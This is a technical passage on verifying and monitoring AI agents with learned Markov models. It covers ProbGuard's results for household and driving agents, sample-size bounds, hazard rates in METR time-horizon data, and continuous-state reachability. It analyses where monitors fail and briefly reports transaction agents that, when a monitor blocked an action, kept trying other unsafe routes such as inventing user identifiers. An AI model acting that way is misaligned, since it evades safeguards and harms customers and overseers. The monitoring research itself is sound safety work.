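Model learning begins by counting transitions. If the traces contain n_i departures from state i, n_ij of them to state j, the simplest estimate of the transition probability is n_ij / n_i. Suppose we observe the agent that always plays safe in the four-state task model, and its 100 attempts lead to 30 successes, 10 failures and 60 returns to the start. The learned chain has transition probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so its success probability is 0.75, as before.

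Counting runs gives the same answer. Each run ends in success or failure, so there were 40 runs, of which 30 succeeded. Bazille and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree on the probability of reaching a failure before returning to the initial state. Estimating one such probability by learning a chain therefore takes no more runs than statistical model checking.

The simple estimate treats transitions that never appear in the traces as impossible. Suppose the same agent makes only 20 attempts, with 8 successes, 12 returns and no failures. The learned chain gives a probability of 0 for eventually failing, instead of 0.25. The chance of seeing no failures in 20 attempts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

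Laplace smoothing avoids such zeros by adding a small number α to the count of every transition that is known to be possible:

P(i, j) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i · α)

Here k_i is the number of possible next states. With α = 1, the counts in the example become 9, 1 and 13, and the estimated failure probability is 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1. This is closer to 0.25, but only because of the choice of α. Bazille and colleagues choose α so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the permitted statistical error. With a permitted error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities, α would be about 0.04 here, and the estimated failure probability about 0.005. A positive estimate in a smoothed chain can therefore come from the smoothing rather than from anything the agent did.

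### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned chain to monitor agents while they work. One of its examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The figures below come from the version revised for a conference in October 2026.

The real situation contains far too many details for a Markov chain, so a domain expert chooses a few yes/no questions, called predicates. In the example there are three:

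- Is the stove on?
- Is the agent in the kitchen?
- Has the agent been away for at least the permitted time?

Each combination of answers to the predicates is an abstract state, which covers every real situation with those answers. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the expert can remove impossible combinations. In the unsafe state, the stove is on, the agent is elsewhere and the time has run out. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

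The program then collects traces, translates them into sequences of abstract states, and counts the transitions. For household agents, it applies Laplace smoothing with α = 1 to the transitions the expert permits. In one chain for the stove example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on in the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%.

While the agent works, ProbGuard determines its current abstract state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there on. This is the result of a PRISM query:

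`P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`

ProbGuard intervenes if the probability is below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, for example, a probability of 0.86 triggers an alert. The monitor can halt the agent or re-prompt its language model with a warning that names the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition. After a warning, the agent can still choose any action.

ProbGuard computes the probability for every abstract state in advance, because the chain doesn't change during operation. Looking up a probability takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states, while a new model-checking calculation would take about 430 milliseconds at every step.

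### Results for household agents

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. They learned a separate chain for each task from 30 traces. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the share of unsafe runs that would remain if someone cancelled runs at random, before they began, until the completion rate fell to the same level.

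| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

The strictest halting rule reduces unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but completed tasks fall from 59.38% to 10.42%. Most of the safety gain comes from the agent doing less, since random cancellation alone would reduce unsafe runs to 7.1%. The monitor still does better than random cancellation at every threshold, so the chain provides useful information.

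Re-prompting leaves fewer unsafe runs than moderate halting (θ = 0.5) and completes more tasks. This is likely because the agent can correct its plan, for example by turning off the stove before it leaves, and then continue. But the chain describes the agent without a monitor, and re-prompting changes the agent's behaviour, so the predictions may no longer be accurate after a warning.

Other agents may respond less well to intervention. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents finished less than 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, even though a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents kept trying other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers.

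### Results for driving

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Several traffic laws set deadlines. For example, a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light has to stop within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds. ProbGuard tracks these deadlines by adding a countdown to the abstract state, as described above. If the countdown runs out, the chain enters an absorbing violation state.

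Each of the seven scenarios had a chain learned from 30 traces. The table gives the average time in seconds between the first alert and the violation. Its last row shows how often the monitor raised an alarm in separate runs without any violation.

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping at a red light (A) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
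| Not stopping at a red light (B) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping at a red light (C) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision (A) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision (B) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned of every violation at every threshold, but its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where every safe run also triggered an alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would also detect every violation, with even longer warnings. Only the results for θ = 0.3 show that ProbGuard can tell dangerous runs from safe ones. At this threshold, four of the seven average warnings are longer than six seconds, and the other three are shorter than one second.

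The false-alarm rate of 0% is also uncertain, because the rule of three applies to false alarms too. The safe runs came from six scenarios. If each had contributed a single run, the true rate could be as high as 39%. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take about 30 safe runs without an alarm.

The first collision scenario, a difficult left turn, shows how the threshold affects the alarms. For a slow car, the learned chain gives a collision risk of about 47% when no road user with priority is ahead and about 57% when one is, so the probabilities of staying safe are about 0.53 and 0.43. At θ = 0.3 neither state triggers an alarm, at 0.5 only the second does, and at 0.7 both do. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chains. The training data may also contribute, since the chains were learned from scenarios designed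 to produce violations, where even ordinary-looking states often lead to one.

The paper compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At its less sensitive settings, REDriver gave much less advance warning than ProbGuard in most scenarios. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard with θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. The comparison omits REDriver's false-alarm rates, so it does not show which monitor is better.

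### How many traces does a guarantee take?

Under a PAC guarantee, a learned chain's reachability probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing this for the single property the monitor checks would take between 185 and 1,016 traces, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The lower number comes from the Okamoto bound, as expected, because for a single property a learned chain gives the same answer as counting runs.

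Their experiments used 30 traces. By the same bound, 30 traces determine a probability only to within about 0.25 at 95% confidence, which is more than the distance between neighbouring thresholds in the tables. The guarantee for a single property also concerns the probability from the initial state. A monitor needs the probabilities from later states too, and only a few traces may pass through some of those states.

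Bazille and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee, which covers all properties in computation tree logic (CTL) at once. CTL is the logic that PCTL extends with probabilities. An analyst with this guarantee can collect the traces first and choose the question later. It requires knowing which transitions are possible, and enough visits to every state:

visits to state i ≥ (1.1 · B)² · H_i

H_i is the number of observations needed to estimate the transition probabilities of state i to within ε. The conditioning factor B is an upper bound on how much an error in the transition probabilities can grow when it carries over to a reachability probability. To keep the error in the reachability probability below ε, the errors in the transition probabilities have to be about B times smaller. This takes about B² times as many observations, which is why B appears squared. The factor 1.1 allows for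 the extra error from smoothing.

For the household tasks, B lies between 1.0 and 481, and the stronger guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces. That is roughly 18 to 3,300 times as many as the experiments used.

For driving, B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. The car's abstract state stays the same from one control cycle to the next with a probability above 99.9%, and the transitions to other states have probabilities below 10⁻⁵, so even a tiny error in them can matter. With B = 10⁷, the formula multiplies the required number of visits by about 10¹⁴. At ten control cycles per second, 10¹⁴ observations would take more than 300,000 years of driving. Wang and colleagues therefore give up the stronger guarantee for driving and use the simple frequencies without smoothing, which means the chain assigns probability zero to any transition that does not occur in the 30 traces.

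A better proof might reduce these numbers, but it could not remove the underlying difficulty. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the number of observations needed to learn a chain's transition probabilities from one long run necessarily depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades and how often the chain visits its least-visited state.

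Rare states were also the main obstacle in the experiments of Bazille and colleagues. One of their models describes nine components that fail and get repaired. A guarantee for all CTL properties must cover what happens after all nine have failed, so the traces must contain this extremely rare state many times. Estimating only how likely the nine failures are doesn't require traces that contain it. In the other models, the guarantee for all properties took only about four to seven times as many observations as the guarantee for one.

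Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method, no matter how many traces it uses, can give a similar guarantee for all properties in linear temporal logic, which describes patterns over whole runs. Any remaining error in a transition probability, however small, leads to an error beyond the permitted limit for some property in this logic.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that ProbGuard has PAC bounds on the accuracy of its warnings, but the published results use too few traces for those bounds to apply. The survey rates the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard as "Very Low", its lowest grade, because the tests cover only two domains. ProbGuard was the only probabilistic monitor in the 38 studies the survey included.

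### Learning the model during operation

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain before the agent starts work, whereas *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns an MDP while the agent runs. Each action is the use of a tool, such as running a test suite, and the transition probabilities describe the tool's possible results. The developer defines the states by hand. The monitor updates the transition frequencies after each recorded step, and from time to time Storm recomputes quantities such as the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of steps.

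Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "Understand the bug", "Try to fix the bug", and terminal states for success and failure. The paper presents this as a demonstration of feasibility. It gives examples of what the monitor might learn, such as that the agent searches the code in 75% of cases after forming a hypothesis. It does not measure whether the computed probabilities are accurate or whether the alerts prevent failures.

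A successor removes the need to define the states by hand. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, learn them from recorded traces as a decision tree. The program records a snapshot of the agent's variables at every tool call, and proceeds as follows:

1. It generates possible yes/no questions about the variables, such as "Has the agent written any files?"
2. It selects the question whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will use next, and divides the snapshots accordingly.
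3. It repeats this for each group until no question improves the prediction enough.
4. It treats each final group as an abstract state, counts the transitions between them, and passes the resulting MDP to Storm.

These states are better suited to predicting tool use than to predicting failures. Suppose an agent always commits its code next, whether or not the tests have passed. The test result then does not help predict the next tool, so the tree may put both situations into one state, although one is much more dangerous. The paper mentions dividing the snapshots by whether the run later violates the requirement, which would address this problem, but the prototype divides them by the next tool because that requires no labelled outcomes.

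The prototype computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Both assume the best choice of tools, so they can understate the risk when the agent chooses differently. Koohestani and colleagues describe them as conservative indicators of risk, and suggest a warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. In the task model, the agent that tosses a coin between the safe and the risky procedure fails with probability 0.43. With enough traces, the learned MDP would give a minimum failure probability of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would never trigger a warning. The traces also show how often the agent chooses each tool, so the monitor could use these frequencies to build the induced Markov chain and compute the agent's own failure probability.

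Koohestani and colleagues also used the learned model to detect unusual runs. Their program multiplies the transition probabilities along a run and flags the run if the product is unusually low compared with earlier runs. They tested it on 1,000 normal traces of randomly generated file operations and 1,000 traces with artificial anomalies, such as extremely long runs or an unusual ratio of reading to writing. The program detected both kinds but raised many false alarms about the ratio, apparently because some abstract states combined situations that were too different.

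The planned remedy is to refine the tree iteratively. When the model checker finds a path that violates a requirement, the program would look for the same sequence of steps in the recorded traces. If no trace contains it, the path may exist only because one abstract state combines situations that never occur in the same run, and the program would split that state. The prototype does not yet include this refinement.

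## What happens to reachability over long horizons?

If an agent fails with the same probability p at every step, it survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it fails within n steps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a probability p = 0.0001 of failing at each step it reaches, the probability that it fails at some point is about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps. For a short run of n steps, n · p is a good approximation. For long runs it is too high, because it counts the risk at steps after the agent has already failed. After about 6,900 steps (ln 2 / p), the agent is as likely to have failed as not. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 steps requires a failure probability of about one in a million per step.

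### When eventual failure is certain

With no limit on the number of steps, the agent's failure probability is 1 for every p above zero. The same is true in any finite Markov chain where failure is reachable from every state a run can visit. If the chain has N states, some path leads from each such state to failure in fewer than N steps. Choose one such path for each state, and let c be the smallest of their probabilities. Wherever the agent is, it fails within the next N steps with probability at least c. It therefore survives k blocks of N steps with probability at most (1 − c)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

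If an agent runs indefinitely with a fixed, nonzero probability of failure at each step, the query `P=? [ F "failure" ]` returns 1 whether the agent is good or bad. For example, suppose two robots each complete a delivery with probability 0.01 per step and immediately start the next one. Robot A fails with probability 0.0001 per step and robot B with probability 0.00000001, but the query returns 1 for both.

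| Question | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever fail? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it fail within 10,000 steps? | 0.63 | 0.0001 |
| Does it fail before completing a delivery? | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| How many steps does it last on average? | 10,000 | 100 million |

The step bound suits a mission of known length. The third question, `P=? [ !"delivered" U "failure" ]`, needs no step bound because each attempt ends in delivery or failure. The risk still accumulates across deliveries. Over 100 deliveries, which take about 10,000 steps, robot A's probability of failure is again 0.63.

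The last row is the mean time to failure. It comes from solving one linear equation per state, m(s) = 1 + Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · m(s′), with m = 0 for failure. Robots with the same mean can differ in how often they fail early. Suppose a third robot fails at its first step with probability 1% and afterwards with probability 1/10,100 per step. It also lasts 10,000 steps on average, but it fails within the first ten steps with probability 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for robot A.

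The conclusion that failure is certain depends on the chain being finite. If an agent's failure probability starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, perhaps because the agent keeps learning, it survives forever with probability 0.81. A finite chain cannot represent this, because it has a smallest positive transition probability. In an MDP, failure is also no longer certain if the agent has a safe place to stop. A robot that can park forever without risk has a minimum failure probability below 1, though under the policy that achieves this minimum, the robot eventually stops making deliveries.

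The probability of eventual success can be equally uninformative. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a system in which a language model writes software and a verification program checks it. The work passes through four stages, and each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ. For any δ above zero, the software eventually passes with probability one. The average number of attempts, 4/δ, is more useful because it varies with δ, from 4.4 at δ = 0.9 to 40 at δ = 0.1. With a limit of 50 attempts, the probability of success at δ = 0.1 drops from one to 0.75.

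Dantas and colleagues ran more than 90,000 trials, and all of them succeeded. But the trials simulated the same chain, so they confirm the arithmetic and provide no evidence about real language models. A model that cannot solve a stage has δ = 0 there. If a model sometimes gives up, the chain needs another absorbing state. With a 0.01 probability of giving up at each attempt, the chance of eventual success for δ = 0.1 falls from 1 to (0.1 / 0.11)⁴, or 0.68.

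### Why small errors in the model matter

A small chance of giving up has such a large effect because the agent faces it many times. The simplest case is a state from which the agent moves to failure with probability a at each step, moves to success with probability b, and otherwise stays where it is. As in the task model, staying only delays the outcome, so the agent's failure probability is

x = a / (a + b)

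If a and b are both 0.00001, the agent fails with probability 0.50. If a is really 0.00002, it fails with probability 0.67, so an error of 0.00001 in a single transition probability changes the answer by 17 percentage points.

A deadline limits how much an error in the model can change the probability of failure. Within 1,000 steps, the agent fails with probability 0.0099 in the first case and 0.0197 in the second, a difference of only about one percentage point. In general, if the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε, the probability of failure within n steps is wrong by at most n · ε. This is because, when the model and the real system run side by side with their random choices matched as closely as possible, they separate with probability at most ε at each step.

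Without a deadline, x depends only on the ratio of a to b, so relative error matters more than absolute error. If an analyst knows b exactly and a to within 10%, the error in x is below three percentage points, however small a and b are. But estimating a that precisely again takes about 384 observed failures, or about 38 million steps in that state if a is 0.00001. ProbGuard's conditioning factor, which was above ten million for driving, measures the same kind of sensitivity.

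The worst mistake is to treat a possible transition as impossible. If b is 0, the agent never fails when a is 0 but certainly fails when a has any positive value.

### What sampling cannot guarantee

A transition that has never appeared in the data may be impossible or only rare. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this uncertainty limits what an agent can learn about unlimited horizons. The paper considers requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never crash". A learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee must find a policy whose probability of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible, with confidence 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

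Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists only if one can always tell within a fixed number of steps whether a run meets the requirement. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never crash" do not. They mention that Alur and colleagues published a weaker version at about the same time.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two buttons. In the first environment, button 1 leads to success with probability p and button 2 leads to failure with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can succeed with probability one by pressing the correct button until it works.

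An agent that has only ever stayed in the waiting state cannot tell the environments apart. A policy that is nearly optimal in one is far from optimal in the other, so in at least one of them the agent picks a good policy with probability at most 1/2. All N sampled presses leave it in the waiting state with probability (1 − p)^N. A confidence of 1 − δ therefore requires

½ · (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

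For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 presses if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small while the number of states stays the same, no fixed number of presses is enough for every environment. The result holds even if the learner can test any action in any state.

A deadline of H steps removes the difficulty. Pressing the right button succeeds within the deadline with probability at most H · p. If this is below ε, every policy is good enough, so the learner doesn't need to find the right button. Otherwise, p is at least ε/H, and the learner will probably discover what the buttons do within a small multiple of H/ε presses.

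The same problem affects the verification of a fixed policy. A chain that always stays in a safe state will usually produce the same traces as one that moves from that state to failure with probability one in a billion at each step, even though the first never fails and the second eventually fails with probability 1. Bazille and colleagues can still give a guarantee for learned Markov chains because they assume that the analyst already knows which transitions are possible.

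Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose sharply as p fell.

Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. One can assume a known lower limit on every positive transition probability, an approach Yang and colleagues credit to a 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues. If that limit is 0.001, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that a button does nothing after about 3,000 presses without any effect. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brázdil and colleagues rewrote the algorithm's proofs after finding errors in the original, and found problems in the earlier learning method it was based on. Fu and Topcu instead assume that the analyst knows how long the model takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

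These assumptions can be reasonable for a machine with known components. For a language-model agent, a smallest transition probability is hard to justify, because the model can produce a huge number of outputs, many of them extremely unlikely. A weaker option is to report whatever interval the data support. Ashok and colleagues use an algorithm that does this within a fixed time budget, but in the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1. Another option is to approximate the LTL objective by discounting. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such approximations are learnable at any fixed discount factor, but this changes the objective.

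### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on AI agents' performance on long tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs for it, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

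Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, such a rate is called a constant hazard. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This may be because a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. The calculation is the same as for the agent with a fixed p, except that each "step" is a minute of human work. METR's horizons do not measure the agent's running time or number of actions, so the rate cannot be used directly in a step-bounded query about those actions.

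Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, since reducing the hazard lengthens both by the same factor. However, any curve that keeps its shape as agents improve would also explain this.

The horizons have grown quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A constant hazard would imply much shorter horizons at higher success rates:

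| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR-type curve with slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

Except for the 27 hours, these figures are illustrative, not measured. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), with β = 0.8. The two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of more than four at 99%.

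*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. If a fault made one task in fifty impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any task length.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) noted that a correction to the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

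### Evidence against a constant hazard

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of about 5.5.

Success also doesn't fall smoothly with the length of a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a human needs for it rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only half of 30-minute tasks.

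Repeated attempts at the same task provide the clearest evidence against a constant hazard shared by all tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, GPT-5's probability of success would be between 0.40 and 0.63 on each of these tasks. With METR's usual six runs per task, all six would have the same result on at most about 7% of the tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds that METR observed.

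Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its chance of failing in the first hour is 29%. If it survives eight hours, its chance of failing in the ninth is only about 9%, because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks. Ord warned about this effect in 2025. It may also explain why the human success rate in METR's data was still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict about 6%, since those data combine people of different ability.

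In 2026 Ord changed position and concluded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton had fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fitted k was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

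However, Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot support this conclusion. If tasks vary in difficulty, a METR-type curve whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon is consistent with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Most of the ratios METR found are in this range.

Repeated runs can help to separate these cases. If a task has a constant hazard λ, two independent runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run of length 2t succeeds. This also holds after averaging over tasks with different λ, as long as longer tasks don't tend to have higher or lower hazards. By the same reasoning, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the single-run 50% horizon. According to Zhao,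 Merlet Echavarría found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Success therefore falls faster with length than it would if each task had a constant hazard.

Zhao analysed METR's data and found no statistically clear case of a falling hazard. The hazard appeared to rise for several leading models, but the evidence was fragile. In METR's newer data, nine of ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on.

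### Do errors build up during a task?

Even the results from repeated runs compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Interpreting them as a hazard that changes during a task requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption directly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to calculate a chain of numbers, each obtained by multiplying the previous one by a given number and adding another. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version.

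In the pilot experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments confirmed that the same steps went wrong more often in longer tasks. One tested gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

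Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Qwen3-8B still made most of the errors when it was given the longer lists but asked for only 24 results. A Markov chain that records only the current step and whether the work is still correct would therefore mispredict tasks of other lengths. Its state would also have to include the length of the input.

Errors also became more frequent within a run. If the hazard were constant, the probability of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the probability for the first 24. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that square on average. This comparison uses a single task length, so it does not depend on the assumption about short and long tasks. But it only shows that the hazard was higher in the second half for some problems, and arithmetic in a single answer is quite different from an agent's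 work with tools.

Restarting from a correct intermediate result largely removed the problem. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true value after step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. In practice, this would require a way to check the intermediate value.

An agent can also reduce the hazard by correcting its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per step and corrects 90% of its mistakes before they ruin the task. The probability of a fatal mistake is then about 0.001 per step, and the half-life grows from 69 steps to about 690. The hazard in this example is constant even though the agent corrects most of its mistakes. Ord, however, took the apparently constant hazard of agents as a sign that they were poor at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer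 model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

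## Can reachability be verified when states are continuous?

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so even a robot in a small room has infinitely many states. A model checker cannot store a value for each one. It can divide the space into a finite number of cells and limit the error this causes, or it can look for a function that proves a bound for all states at once. Both approaches give guarantees when a few numbers describe the system, but the computation required grows very quickly with each added number.

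### From sums to integrals

In a finite MDP, each next state has its own probability. When states are continuous, a single next state usually has probability zero, so the model uses a density t(y | x, a), the probability per unit of length, area or volume around the next state y. The probability of landing in a region is the integral of the density over that region.

Take a reach-avoid property with a limit of N steps. Let G be the goal and S the set of permitted states, including the goal. If V_k(x) is the probability of success for an agent that is in state x at step k, then

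V_N(x) = 1 if x is in G, and 0 otherwise

and at every earlier step

V_k(x) = 1, if x is in G

V_k(x) = 0, if x is outside S

V_k(x) = ∫ V_(k+1)(y) · t(y | x, μ_k(x)) dy, for every other x

Here μ_k(x) is the action that the policy chooses at step k. The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, as in a finite model. For the best policy, the recursion uses the highest value of the integral that any action gives. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) derives recursions of this kind for entering a set and for staying inside one. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues) credits the reach-avoid version to Summers and Lygeros (2010).

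The recursion is exact, but it rarely leads to a formula. Suppose a room's temperature has to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, and each step changes it by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. One step before the end, the probability of staying in range is the difference between two values of the normal distribution function, which a spreadsheet can compute. Two steps before the end, the probability is an integral involving that function, and this integral has no simple formula. A horizon of 100 steps needs 100 nested integrals. Schmid and Lygeros (2022) note in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* that closed formulas typically do not exist for nonlinear systems either.

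Abate and colleagues solved their recursion numerically for a building with two rooms. The heating can warm only one room at a time, and both rooms have to stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees for ten hours, or 60 steps. A command to switch the heating works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1 and leads to the wrong setting with probability 0.1. For some starting temperatures well inside the range, the best policy keeps both rooms in range with probability at least 0.97. The probability is lower near the edges of the range, where a delayed command or a random change in temperature can cause a failure. Until the last few steps, the best action hardly depends on the time.

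Abate and colleagues point out that a best policy may not exist. If an agent can choose any speed below 1, and faster is always safer, then any policy can be slightly improved. A best policy always exists if the number of actions is finite and the number of steps is limited.

### Dividing the space into cells

Gridding replaces the continuous system with a finite one. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, describe a program that does this in the following steps:

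1. It divides the permitted region into cells and chooses one point in each cell to represent it.
2. From each of these points, it computes the probability of landing in each cell. These become the transition probabilities of a finite Markov chain, or of an MDP if the agent still has choices.
3. It turns everything outside the region into one absorbing state.
4. It computes the reachability probability itself or exports the model to PRISM.

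The finite model treats all points in a cell as if they were the representative point, which causes an error. For a Markov chain and a horizon of N steps, the error in the probability is at most

N · h · δ · L

where δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell and L is the volume of the region. The Lipschitz constant h limits how fast the density changes with the current state. Moving the current state by a distance δ changes the density at any next state by at most h · δ, and so changes the probability of any set of next states by at most h · δ · L. Over N steps, these errors add up in the same way as errors in a model's transition probabilities.

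Suppose the region is a cube with sides of length 1, h is 1, and, for simplicity, δ is the width of a cell. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 over 100 steps then requires cells of width 0.0001. That is 10,000 cells along each side and 10¹² in the cube, whereas value iteration is already difficult with more than a few million states. With a million cells, each would be 0.01 wide and the error bound would be 1, which is uninformative because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

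The same thing happens in a published one-dimensional example. Lavaei and colleagues consider the temperature of a room over 100 steps, with cells 0.005 degrees wide and a constant of 0.39. This constant already accounts for all next states, so the bound doesn't include the volume. For a given policy, the finite model's probability is within 0.19 of the true one. But when the policy has not been chosen, the constant must also cover changes in the heating, which have a much larger effect. The bound on the difference between the best probability in the finite model and the best in the real room is then 8.51. For the finite model's best policy, the bound on the difference between its probabilities in the model and in the room is 17.02. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, neither bound is useful.

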